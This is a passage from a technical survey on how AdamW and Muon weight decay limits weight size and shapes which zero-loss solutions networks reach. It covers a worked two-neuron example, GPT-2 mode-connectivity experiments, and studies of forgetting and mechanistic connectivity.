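The weights therefore grow from 4 towards 1/λ = 5 and stop there. Without weight decay, b would increase by 0.04 at every step forever. Similarly, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) note in *Muown* that the largest singular values in real networks drift upward during training if Muon has no weight decay.

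### What the optimizers minimise

The limit also changes the problem that the optimizer solves. We can rewrite the step as

θ′ = (1 − ηλ)·θ + ηλ·(−u/λ)

This is a weighted average of the current weights and the point −u/λ, which lies on the edge of the allowed region. For an idealised AdamW that uses only the signs of the gradients, −u/λ is the corner where the loss would be lowest if its current slope held across the whole region, and every weight there equals 1/λ or −1/λ. Each step moves the weights a small fraction of the way towards such a corner. This is the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical way to minimise a function within a bounded region.

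Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove a corresponding result for AdamW itself. If its weights converge, they converge to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

minimise L(θ), with every weight at most 1/λ in size

At a KKT point, no small move within the allowed region reduces the loss to first order. The theorem requires full-batch gradients and step sizes that never increase but sum to infinity.

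It also requires β₁ ≤ β₂, where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly past gradients fade from Adam's two running averages. A single AdamW update can exceed 1. With the default values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a sudden gradient after a long run of zeros gives an update of 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. Xie and Li therefore bound the average update. That bound can fail if β₁ is larger than β₂, and they give an example where AdamW converges outside the limit.

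They also trained a small two-layer transformer with λ = 1 and λ = 2, using the entire text collection at every step. The largest weight stayed within the limit when β₁ = β₂, and also when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. It exceeded the limit at the default values because ηλ was at least 0.003, which is large compared with 1 − β₂ = 0.001. This failure is less likely in ordinary training, which uses much weaker decay. For example, a step size of 0.001 with λ = 0.1 gives ηλ = 0.0001.

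*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves the equivalent result for Muon, with the largest singular value in place of the largest weight. It shows that Muon belongs to the Lion-K family of optimizers, each defined by a convex function. When that function is a norm, as it is for Muon, weight decay imposes a limit of this kind. The result is stronger in that it proves convergence under certain conditions instead of assuming it, and it allows noisy gradients if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. But the proof assumes a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and an exact update with all singular values equal to 1, which Muon's Newton–Schulz procedure only approximates. If the largest singular value of the updates is c instead of 1, the limit becomes c/λ.

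These limits are often too large to constrain the weights in practice. Li, Dong and Lin (2025), in *On the O(√d/K^(1/4)) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm*, trained two image classifiers and a GPT-2 model with λ between 0.01 and 0.1. The largest weight stayed below the limit of 1/λ, which was between 10 and 100, throughout training. Weight decay can still affect the result inside the limit. In a one-weight example, Li and colleagues place the minimum of the loss at 5 and give AdamW very noisy gradients. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, well above the minimum, yet AdamW does not converge to 5. The noise inflates the denominator of the update, which weakens the pull towards the minimum, while weight decay keeps its full strength. By a rough calculation, the two balance at a weight of about 0.25. This doesn't contradict Xie and Li's theorem, which assumes noiseless gradients, but gradients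 in real training are noisy.

The argument also depends on the kind of weight decay. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) proposes a version that preserves the original training objective, so an optimizer using it may not solve the same constrained problem.

### The regularised solution set

Zhang and colleagues apply these limits to two-layer ReLU networks without biases. The regularised solution set of an optimizer contains every setting of the weights that fits the training data exactly and also obeys the optimizer's limit:

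f(x) = y for every training example, and R ≤ 1/λ

For AdamW, R is the size of the largest weight in either layer. For Muon, R is the larger of the input-weight matrix's largest singular value and the Euclidean norm of the output weights. A higher λ makes the set smaller, and above some value of λ the set is empty because no perfect solution has small enough weights.

If AdamW or Muon converges to a perfect fit under the conditions above, the fit lies in that optimizer's regularised solution set. The KKT theorems do not determine where in the set it lies, because with squared error the gradient is zero at every perfect fit, so every point of the set is a KKT point. Zhang and colleagues therefore study the whole set rather than a single preferred solution.

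### Why one optimizer's solutions are connected

If the hidden layer is wide enough, each of these sets is connected. Nguyen's theorem for N + 1 neurons does not imply this, because the path in its proof can use weights of any size. Here, every point on the path must stay within the optimizer's limit on weight size.

For Muon, the proof merges neurons that have the same activation pattern and whose output weights have the same sign. On the training data, two such neurons i and j act like a single neuron, because ReLU treats every example in the same way for both. To merge them, multiply the input and output weights of neuron i by √(1 − t), and let neuron j take over the rest:

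aⱼ(t)² = aⱼ² + t·aᵢ²

wⱼ(t) = (t·|aᵢ|·wᵢ + |aⱼ|·wⱼ) / |aⱼ(t)|

As t goes from 0 to 1, the predictions on the training data and the sum of the squared output weights stay the same, and the largest singular value of the input weights never rises. For example, two neurons with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights of 1 merge into one neuron with input weights of about (0.71, 0.71) and an output weight of about 1.41. The largest singular value is 1 before and after.

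If P is the number of possible activation patterns, at most 2P neurons remain after merging, one for each pattern and sign, so a network with 4P neurons can hold two merged solutions at once. The path scales all the weights of the first solution by √(1 − t) and those of the second by √t. The output is a weighted average of two perfect fits, so the loss stays at zero. Both solutions satisfy the limit, so the mixture does too. The same proof works for normalised gradient descent with momentum, which limits the sum of the squared weights.

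For AdamW, merging can break the limit. If no weight exceeds 1/λ, then the product of a neuron's output weight and any of its input weights is at most 1/λ². Two identical neurons that are both at the limit contribute twice as much, which no single neuron can do. Zhang and colleagues instead raise each active neuron's output weight to 1/λ in size, lower its input weights to compensate, and make all neurons with the same pattern and sign identical. They then continuously reduce the network to a solution with no more neurons than it needs. AdamW's set is connected at any width of at least

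4P·(1 + λ²M)

where M depends only on the data. Stronger weight decay can require a wider network, because each neuron can contribute less.

These widths are usually very large. Ten inputs in general position in three dimensions have 92 activation patterns, so the theorem for Muon requires 368 neurons. Nguyen's theorem, which is for networks with biases, requires only 11 to connect the whole zero-loss set. Kim and colleagues had found that the optimal solutions of a penalised loss become connected as the width grows. Their result covers the solutions with the smallest penalty, whereas the sets here contain every zero-loss solution within a limit.

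### When the two sets meet

Two solution sets can each be connected and still not overlap. Zhang and colleagues fix one optimizer's weight decay and increase the other's, at a width where both sets are connected. Suppose we fix AdamW's weight decay λ and raise Muon's from zero. Muon's set can only lose solutions as its limit tightens, so either it still overlaps with AdamW's set at the highest Muon λ for which it contains any solutions, or there is a single threshold above which the two sets no longer overlap.

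Above the threshold, every path between the two sets must pass outside both of them. A zero-loss path still exists, because the whole zero-loss set is connected at this width, but it passes through zero-loss solutions whose weights exceed both limits. Large networks can therefore have separate AdamW and Muon sets in a single component. The two sets can be in different components only if the network is narrow enough for the zero-loss set itself to split.

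### Two neurons and four inputs

The smallest case of Zhang and colleagues' construction has two neurons, no biases and four training inputs. The inputs are

u = (0.833, 0.167), v = (−0.833, 1.833), −u and −v

and all four targets are 1. (The exact coordinates are 5/6, 1/6, −5/6 and 11/6.)

A neuron without a bias cannot be active on both u and −u, because w·(−u) = −(w·u). One neuron must therefore fit u on its own and the other must fit −u, and the same holds for v and −v. Since the targets are positive, both output weights must be positive.

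Suppose that the first neuron fits u and v. The product p = a₁w₁ must then satisfy p·u = 1 and p·v = 1, and the only solution is p = (1, 1). The second neuron fits −u and −v, so a₂w₂ = (−1, −1). Together they compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = |x₁ + x₂|

If the first neuron fits u and −v instead, the same calculation gives p = (1.2, 0), and the network computes 1.2|x₁|.

In both cases, a₁ and a₂ can be any positive numbers as long as w₁ = p/a₁ and w₂ = −p/a₂. Each choice of p therefore gives a connected two-dimensional surface, matching the count of six weights minus four constraints. Swapping the two neurons gives another copy of each surface, so the zero-loss set has four components, or two if we ignore the order of the neurons.

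Next, we need the smallest weights, measured by the max norm, that each component allows. A neuron has to produce the largest entry of p as a product of two weights, so the larger of those weights is at least the square root of that entry. We can reach this minimum by setting both a₁ and a₂ to that square root.

Under Muon's norm, let ‖p‖ be the length of p. The largest singular value of the input weights is

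‖p‖·√(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²)

and the length of the list of output weights is √(a₁² + a₂²). The product of these two numbers is smallest when a₁ = a₂, where it equals 2‖p‖. The larger of the two is therefore at least √(2‖p‖), and a suitable common value of a₁ and a₂ reaches this.

| Vector p | Largest entry | Length | Smallest max norm | Smallest operator norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.682 |
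| (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.095 | 1.549 |

(1, 1) has the smaller max norm because its largest entry is smaller, while (1.2, 0) has the smaller operator norm because it is shorter. If AdamW's limit is at least 1 but below 1.095, its regularised solution set contains only networks that compute |x₁ + x₂|. If Muon's limit is at least 1.549 but below 1.682, its set contains only networks that compute 1.2|x₁|.

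When Muon is used, AdamW normally trains the output weights. To account for this, we can limit the size of each output weight instead of the length of the whole list. With the same λ for both layers, the smallest norms become 1.414 for (1, 1) and 1.303 for (1.2, 0). The ranking stays the same, so the split does not depend on the simplification of applying Muon to the output weights.

### Why every path has a barrier

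The dot products w₁·u and w₁·v have the same sign in every network that computes |x₁ + x₂| and opposite signs in every network that computes 1.2|x₁|. At least one of them must therefore pass through zero on any continuous path from one kind of network to the other.

Suppose w₁·u is zero at some point. The first neuron is then off for both u and −u, and the second can respond to only one of them, so the network outputs 0 for the other, whose target is 1. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, this example alone contributes ½. The same reasoning applies to v. Swapping the neurons does not help, since it doesn't change whether the signs are equal or opposite.

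The lower bound on the barrier can't be raised, because the loss on some paths peaks at exactly ½. For example, the first neuron can gradually stop fitting v and then replace the second neuron in fitting −v, after which the second can learn v. In the middle stage, the network outputs 0 for v and fits the other three inputs. By comparison, a network with all weights at zero has a loss of 2.

### Spare neurons join the two solutions

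With four neurons, a zero-loss path connects these two functions. This calculation is not in Zhang and colleagues' paper, but it takes only two steps. Start with the network that computes |x₁ + x₂|, with input weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and output weights of 1. Add a second pair of neurons with input weights (1.2, 0) and (−1.2, 0) and output weights of 0, which changes nothing. Then lower the first pair's output weights to 1 − t while raising the second pair's to t. The output is

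(1 − t)·|x₁ + x₂| + t·1.2|x₁|

Both functions equal 1 on all four inputs, so their weighted average does too, and the loss is zero from t = 0 to t = 1.

Even three neurons are enough. Let the first neuron fit u and v, let the second fit −u and −v, and leave the third idle. Three exchanges then lead to the other function:

1. The third neuron takes over v from the first.
2. The first neuron takes over −v from the second.
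3. The second neuron takes over v from the third, which is idle again.

During each exchange, one neuron's output on the relevant input rises from 0 to 1 while the other's falls from 1 to 0, and the outputs on the other inputs stay fixed. In the first exchange, for example, the products of the output and input weights change from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.5) for the first neuron and from (0, 0) to (−0.1, 0.5) for the third. One spare neuron is enough to remove the barrier, as in the exclusive-or network.

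### How narrow the conditions are

The theorem holds only if λ falls within a narrow range for each optimizer. In the two-neuron example, the range is about 0.91 to 1 for AdamW and 0.59 to 0.65 for Muon. The regularised solution set is empty above the range and contains networks of both kinds below it.

For example, if AdamW's λ stays at 1, its set contains only one solution, apart from the order of the neurons, and all of that solution's weights are 1 or −1. If we lower Muon's λ to 0.55, Muon's set gains some networks that compute |x₁ + x₂|. A zero-loss path joins these networks to AdamW's solution, although the two sets still don't overlap. When Muon's λ is 0.5 or below, its set contains AdamW's solution.

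Typical values of λ are much lower. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) uses at most 0.2 in all its experiments, and Zhang and colleagues found 0.1 best for both optimizers in their small GPT-2 models. At λ = 0.1 both limits are 10, and in the two-neuron example both sets contain parts of all four components. The ranges of λ that produce the separation depend on the scale of the data, however. Multiplying all the targets by 100 lowers the ranges by a factor of ten, so AdamW's becomes 0.091 to 0.1. But the ranges stay narrow relative to their values, so a small change in λ removes the separation at any scale.

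Zhang and colleagues' construction works for any number of inputs d from 2 upwards, with two neurons and 2d training examples. The zero-loss set then has 2ᵈ components. The solutions that the max norm favours compute |x₁ + … + x_d|, and those that the operator norm favours compute L|x₁|, where L can be any number between 1 and √d. For L = √d/2, the smallest operator norm is d^(1/4), as the proof correctly finds. The statement of the proposition misprints it as d^(1/4)/√2. In the examples below, AdamW's range of λ narrows as d grows, while Muon's first widens and then narrows:

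| d | L | λ for AdamW | λ for Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.913 to 1 | 0.595 to 0.645 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.968 to 1 | 0.427 to 0.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.980 to 1 | 0.306 to 0.316 |

The ranges don't overlap in any of these cases, so the theorem never applies to AdamW and Muon with the same λ. Practitioners usually tune weight decay separately for each optimizer, which makes this limitation less important.

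### Where training would actually end

Even within these ranges, the theorem covers only runs that reach zero loss, and a run may not. With λ = 0.95, AdamW's limit is about 1.05, which rules out 1.2|x₁|. But suppose that the first neuron has already learned to respond to u and −v. AdamW need not then switch to |x₁ + x₂|. It can stop at the best function of the same kind that the limit allows, which is approximately

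|1.108x₁ − 0.038x₂|

The loss there is only about 0.007. No small change within the limit lowers it, so Xie and Li's theorem allows AdamW to converge to this point. The loss would have to rise to at least ½ before the network could reach a perfect fit within its limit. Muon with λ = 0.62 has a similar local minimum close to |x₁ + x₂|, with a loss of about 0.01.

The starting weights could therefore matter more than the optimizer in this example. If AdamW and Muon start from the same weights, they may both end close to the same function. The limit would then leave a small error in one of them instead of putting it in a different component.

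Zhang and colleagues prove that, for Muon and related optimizers, every point in the regularised solution set is the end of some run, but the run in their proof starts at that same point. The gradient is zero there, and the proof uses an idealised rule that allows an update chosen to cancel the weight decay exactly. In a standard implementation, the gradient-based update would be zero when the gradient and momentum are zero, so weight decay would begin to shrink the weights. The proof therefore does not show which solutions training reaches from a random start, or how often.

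An experiment on the two-neuron network, which has only six weights, could show how often AdamW and Muon end in each component. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 models in their experiments, so their results do not answer this question.

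## What happens when real networks are trained with different optimizers

In the two-neuron network, we could list every component of the zero-loss set and check which ones the limits of AdamW and Muon allow. Nobody can do this for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead train networks with different optimizers, then measure the loss along paths between them or compare what they learned.

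### Straight lines and flat slices

Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST. They used five standard optimizers, including SGD and Adam, with the same starting weights and batches. They measured the loss on flat slices of parameter space, such as the triangle with corners at the starting weights and two trained networks. For every pair of optimizers, a region of high loss separated the two trained networks in the slice.

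VGG networks with an error of about 11% also disagreed with each other on about 8% of the validation images, so they were not just copies of one network with its units reordered.

A flat slice can show a barrier on the straight line between two solutions, but not whether a curved path goes around it. Such a barrier is also weak evidence about the optimizers, because changing a single weight at initialisation was enough to produce one in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, and replacing SGD with Adam changes almost every weight from the first step.

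In a second, more informative experiment, Im and colleagues switched optimizers after 50, 100 or 150 of 200 epochs. Even the latest switch led to a different minimum, judging by the loss along the straight line between the switched and unswitched networks. Frankle and colleagues, by contrast, found that copies of a VGG-16 made after 1.5% of training stayed linearly connected when only the SGD noise differed. Changing the optimizer therefore seems to disturb training much more than changing the data order. But each optimizer had its own learning rate, so the switch changed that too, in one case from 0.001 with Adam to 0.01 with SGD.

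### Curves between differently trained networks

In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) tested whether curve finding still works when the two networks were trained in different ways. They trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, then trained six variants. One used Adam, and the others changed the batch size (from 100 to 4,000), the learning-rate schedule, the weight decay, the scale of the initial weights or the data augmentation.

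A chain with one bend joined the reference network to each variant. After a few epochs of training the bend, every network on the chain was almost as accurate on validation images as the two at its ends. Any two of the seven networks are therefore connected by a path through the reference. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) also plotted the losses in a follow-up, *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, and found that networks on the chains tended to overfit.

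This method can detect a path around a barrier, which a flat slice cannot. It can't show whether Adam and SGD tend to reach different regions, since it also connects pairs of networks that were both trained with SGD.

In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu (2026) used another path-finding method to compare SGD with a quasi-Newton optimizer, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. When the networks were fitted extensively to the training data, the quasi-Newton method found deeper and more isolated minima that SGD did not reach. Part of this difference may come from how far each optimizer lowered the training loss.

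### GPT-2 models trained with AdamW and Muon

Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, with 30.5 million parameters, on each of five text collections ranging from 45 million to 1.1 billion tokens. Each model trained for 15,000 steps, or about 983 million tokens, which is one pass through the largest collection and more than 20 through the smallest. The researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer and collection, and report averages over five seeds.

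To connect two models, they began with the matching procedure of Theus and colleagues, which aligns neurons, attention heads and the axes of the residual stream. They then added a bend point, initially halfway between the models, and trained it together with the alignment. The table gives the barriers in validation loss between models trained with the same optimizer.

| Text collection | AdamW, straight | AdamW, bent | Muon, straight | Muon, bent |
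|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

A barrier of 0.45 raises perplexity by 57%, while one of 0.06 raises it by 6%, so the bend removes most of the barrier that remains after matching. The bend is a complete extra network with its own training, so it is unsurprising that it does better than a point on a straight line.

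For the path from AdamW to Muon, Zhang and colleagues used a larger model with eight layers, trained on One Billion Word. They give its size as about 50 million parameters, but the listed dimensions imply at least 150 million. They followed the singular values of a weight matrix in the feed-forward part of the network and summarised them by the stable rank:

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4. If one of them doubles, the stable rank falls to 1.75, because a single direction now dominates.

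| Position on the path | Stable rank | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AdamW) | 60.6 | 3.51 |
| 0.1 | 61.1 | 3.53 |
| 0.3 | 77.8 | 3.55 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 3.53 |
| 0.7 | 108.1 | 3.55 |
| 0.9 | 123.3 | 3.52 |
| 1 (Muon) | 139.9 | 3.48 |

The stable rank more than doubles along the path, while the loss stays between 3.48 and 3.55. The barrier measured at these seven points is about 0.06, similar to those on the bent paths between small models trained with the same optimizer. The stable rank stayed roughly constant when both ends were trained with the same optimizer, so the method alone does not cause the steady rise. Zhang and colleagues trained the bend with Adam and found a similar transition when they used Muon instead.

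### Different solutions without separate components

Two optimizers can reach different solutions even when no loss barrier separates the solutions. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove this for linear regression with a single training example. Suppose the example has input (2, 1) and target 1, so the perfect solutions form the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. Starting from zero, an idealised Adam that uses only the signs of the gradient raises both weights equally and ends at (⅓, ⅓). Muon follows the direction of the input and ends at (0.4, 0.2). Even without weight decay, each optimizer finds the perfect solution that is smallest in the norm matching that optimizer. Every point between the two solutions also fits the example exactly, so they lie in the same basin as well as the same connected component.

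The GPT-2 results fit this picture better than the one from the two-neuron network. The weights look different, but a low-loss path joins them. If the loss does not spike between the measured points, the AdamW model and an aligned copy of the Muon model lie in the same component of the sublevel set at a loss of about 3.55.

Language-model loss does not reach zero, so the path is not evidence about the components of a zero-loss set. The two models could also be in separate components of the set of parameters whose loss is at most slightly above theirs. Zhang and colleagues measured validation loss, whereas the theorems concern training loss.

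It is also unclear whether the models are in different basins, because Zhang and colleagues report straight-line barriers only for pairs trained with the same optimizer. If the barrier between an AdamW model and a Muon model were no higher than those, the choice of optimizer would affect connectivity no more than the choice of seed.

The difference in stable rank is also unlikely to come from the weight limits in the theory. The tuned weight decay was 0.1 for AdamW and 0.01 for Muon, so the limits were 10 and 100 respectively, which is probably too loose to have much effect. A simpler explanation is that Muon's updates have nearly equal singular values, so they spread changes over more directions.

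Entropic forces could still keep training from moving along the path. Di Carlo and colleagues measured forces of this kind and found that they acted faster under Adam than under plain SGD.

### Better results on other texts

Zhang and colleagues also tested the paths from AdamW to Muon on text from other datasets. For example, they evaluated models trained on enwik8, which is Wikipedia text, on Stories. In nearly all cases, the loss on the unfamiliar text had a negative barrier, meaning it fell below the straight-line interpolation of the losses at the two ends. They plot these gains but do not state their size.

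Even when the barrier is negative, the networks on the path can all be worse than the better of the two originals. If the two ends had losses of 6.0 and 5.0 on the unfamiliar text, a midpoint with a loss of 5.3 would have a barrier of −0.2 but still be worse than the better end. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to differences between the models that the two optimizers produce, but they report no such test for pairs trained with the same optimizer, and the paths between those pairs might show similar gains.

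### Common facts, rare facts and forgetting

Other studies find that Muon produces flatter spectra. Qu and colleagues found a higher stable rank in the attention matrices of a 561-million-parameter language model. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, averaged over ten seeds, Muon's spectra were flatter than Adam's throughout training.

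Wang and colleagues connect this to how a network learns rare facts. They treat a weight matrix as a memory that maps a question vector to an answer vector. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has to store a common fact with frequency c₁ and a rare one with frequency c₂, and each answer vector equals its question vector.

- If the facts lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the downhill direction is a diagonal matrix with entries c₁ and c₂. Gradient descent learns the common fact faster. Muon sets both singular values to 1, and an Adam that uses only signs sets both entries to 1, so both optimizers learn the two facts equally fast.
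- If the facts lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), every entry of the downhill direction is positive. Adam's step is then a matrix filled with ones, which turns (1, −1) into zero, so the rare fact makes no progress. Muon's step is still the identity matrix and treats the facts equally.

Wang and colleagues prove that this extends to many facts represented by orthogonal vectors. Muon learns all the facts at nearly the same rate whichever orthogonal vectors represent them, whereas how evenly Adam learns them depends on the vectors.

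They then trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon, Adam and SGD all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often, but Muon did much better than Adam on those who appeared rarely. Muon's advantage shrank when people differed less in how often they appeared.

This comparison stops the optimizers after the same number of steps, not at the same loss. In similar models trained on web text, Muon reached a loss of 3.565 after 10,000 steps, while Adam reached 3.924. Some of Muon's advantage on rare facts may therefore come from its lower loss. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in a one-layer model by comparing the optimizers at equal loss. Muon was balanced for both sets of vectors they tested, and the simplified Adam for only one. But the imbalance shrank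 for every optimizer once it had learned all the facts well, so Adam might catch up with longer training.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce, as well as for speed. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order, using SGD, AdamW and Shampoo. Shampoo, like Muon, accounts for how the weights in a matrix interact. In each of ten trials, the three optimizers started from identical weights, with separately tuned settings and early stopping on each task. The Shampoo networks forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their hidden neurons' responses varied in fewer directions.

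In a second test, the networks learned the digits two at a time. Those trained with Adam kept high accuracy only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate, while those trained with Shampoo retained some accuracy on earlier pairs.

Shampoo's narrower responses don't necessarily contradict Muon's flatter spectra, because the former were measured in hidden responses and the latter in weights, on very different tasks. Pascanu and colleagues also describe training as jumping between basins early on, and say the optimizer influences which basin it reaches. Their experiments show differences in behaviour, but they did not measure the loss along paths between the networks.

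### Changing optimizer between training stages

If AdamW and Muon leave a model in different regions, fine-tuning with the other optimizer might damage it. Qu and colleagues pretrained one 561-million-parameter model with each optimizer, tuned them to similar benchmark scores, and fine-tuned both on WikiText-2. The table shows the lowest validation perplexity across the learning rates tried, divided by the perplexity before fine-tuning.

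| Fine-tuning | Muon-pretrained | Adam-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

Keeping the same optimizer gave lower perplexity for both models, but the difference was small, especially for the Adam-pretrained one. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, narrowed the gap. The best learning rates were also smaller when the optimizer changed, which suggests that large updates from a different optimizer disrupt what the model has learned.

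In a larger test, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) found that switching optimizers between training stages did little harm (*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*). They pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 24 billion tokens, choosing a Muon or an AdamW update at random at each step. They used seven probabilities of choosing Muon, ranging from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned every model at each of the same seven probabilities and averaged the scores on six benchmarks.

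This design distinguishes a penalty for switching optimizers from the general advantage of either one. A pair's interaction is its score minus the score predicted from the average effects of its pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers. If switching hurts performance, matched pairs should have positive interactions. The interaction was −0.2 points for AdamW followed by AdamW and +0.2 for Muon followed by Muon, so matching gave no consistent benefit. Using more Muon during fine-tuning helped regardless of the pretraining optimizer.

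Longer pretraining may change this. Zhao and colleagues also pretrained models on 193 billion tokens. Fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW raised the Muon-pretrained model's average score from 24.7 to 27.6, while the AdamW-pretrained model scored about 22 with either optimizer. By the same calculation, the interaction for matched pairs is +0.75 points, compared with +0.1 for the corresponding models with shorter pretraining. This is more than variation between fine-tuning seeds would explain, but there was only one pretrained model per optimizer.

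Forgetting also depends on the pretraining optimizer. In the tests with 24 billion tokens, models forgot less of their pretraining data during fine-tuning when the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers matched, and Muon-pretrained models forgot less on average. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* finds a similar advantage for Muon-pretrained models with 60 million parameters after 1.2 billion tokens, which is also 20 tokens per parameter. But from 19.2 billion tokens onwards, the AdamW-pretrained models had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. The fine-tuning optimizer hardly affected the Muon-pretrained models, so their greater forgetting comes from pretraining.

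Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer runs. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised loss on the pretraining data by about 0.04 for the model pretrained with Muon and 0.01 for the one pretrained with AdamW, whichever optimizer they used for the reinforcement learning.

These studies do not measure the loss between models, and sharper curvature in the loss around a model can be enough to make it forget more.

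### Separating the optimizer from its settings

Differences caused by the learning rate can be mistaken for effects of the optimizer. When Zhao and colleagues continued pretraining at one fixed learning rate, keeping the original optimizer gave lower loss than switching to another. The advantage disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each combination of optimizers. They had already scaled Muon's updates to about the same average size as AdamW's, so matching average update sizes is not enough for a fair comparison.

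The learning rate schedule can also create a loss barrier on the straight line between two points in a single run, even when the optimizer stays the same. Gotmare and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with SGD and repeatedly raised the learning rate back to its starting value. The training loss rose on the straight line between the network at epoch 70 and the same run at epoch 150. When the learning rate only decreased, they found no barrier between the stages they compared.

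Zhang and colleagues used different learning-rate schedules for AdamW and Muon. AdamW's rate rose during a short warm-up and then fell along a cosine curve, while Muon's had no warm-up and stayed constant before falling. With the best settings found for the small models, the final losses still differed by less than 0.03 on every text collection, so unequal progress is a much smaller concern here than in the web-text runs of Wang and colleagues.

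AdamW also trained part of each Muon model. If that part included the token embeddings and the output layer, as is usual, it made up about five sixths of the small model's parameters. The comparison is therefore mainly between ways of training the matrices inside the layers.

Switching optimizers partway through a run changes more than the update rule. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) points out that Muon does not keep AdamW's running average of squared gradients, so a run that switches from Muon to AdamW has to start with an estimate of it. An adaptation of Frankle and colleagues' copying test could help isolate the optimizer's effect by continuing one copy of a partly trained model with AdamW and another with Muon, then comparing them at equal loss. Comparing pairs that continue with the same optimizer but different learning rates or schedules would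 show how much of any barrier comes from those settings.

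## Whether networks in different basins behave differently

Pascanu and colleagues found that networks trained with different optimizers behave differently. To link such differences to basins, we need to know whether a loss barrier between two networks reflects a difference in how they make predictions. It may not, because a barrier can separate a network from a copy of itself whose neurons have been reordered, and the copy makes the same predictions. A barrier that remains after we match the two networks' neurons is more informative.

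### Mechanisms as shared invariances

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, describe a network's mechanism by what the network ignores. They assume that independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each image. A network is invariant to a factor if its loss on the data set does not rise when we change that factor at random and keep the others fixed. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors. Suppose most cows in a set of photographs stand on grass. A network that recognises cows by shape still works if we swap the backgrounds, but one that relies on the grass fails.

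This measure is coarse because two networks can misclassify different images and still count as similar. The result also depends on which factors the researchers choose to vary.

Lubana and colleagues added misleading cues to standard images. In their version of CIFAR-10, some or all of the training images contain a small box whose position depends on the class, and networks learn to use the box more readily than the object. They trained some ResNet-18 and VGG-13 classifiers on these images and others on plain images. The networks trained on plain images ignored the boxes, so both kinds of network classified images with boxes well.

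Bézier curves joined the two kinds of network with little loss of accuracy on the data used to find the curves. But when the boxes were in random positions, accuracy varied along the curves, so the mechanism changed on the way. The straight line between the networks had a barrier, even after Lubana and colleagues matched them with the *Git Re-Basin* method that pairs neurons by their responses.

That barrier is weak evidence on its own. *Git Re-Basin* also found barriers after matching between CIFAR-10 classifiers of normal width trained the same way, so a pair with different mechanisms would probably have one anyway. A second experiment largely avoids this problem by comparing a network with its own fine-tuned version. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with boxes, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on plain images. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network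 stayed linearly connected to the original on images with boxes and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network ignored the box. When every original training image contained a box, even a small learning rate led to a barrier, because the network had learned nothing reusable about the objects.

### Forcing a network across a barrier

Lubana and colleagues then used barriers to change a network's mechanism. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on 2,500 plain images with two extra terms in the loss. The barrier term pushes the loss on images with boxes towards 1 along the straight line between the fine-tuned and original networks. For each class, the invariance term brings the network's average internal responses to images with and without boxes closer together. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds, when 80% of the original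 training images had boxes. In the last column, the correct label is the one the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box scores about 10%.

| Fine-tuning | Plain images | With box | Box moved at random | Box kept, image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.001 | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.01 | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Invariance term only | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
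| Barrier term only | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |
| Both terms | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

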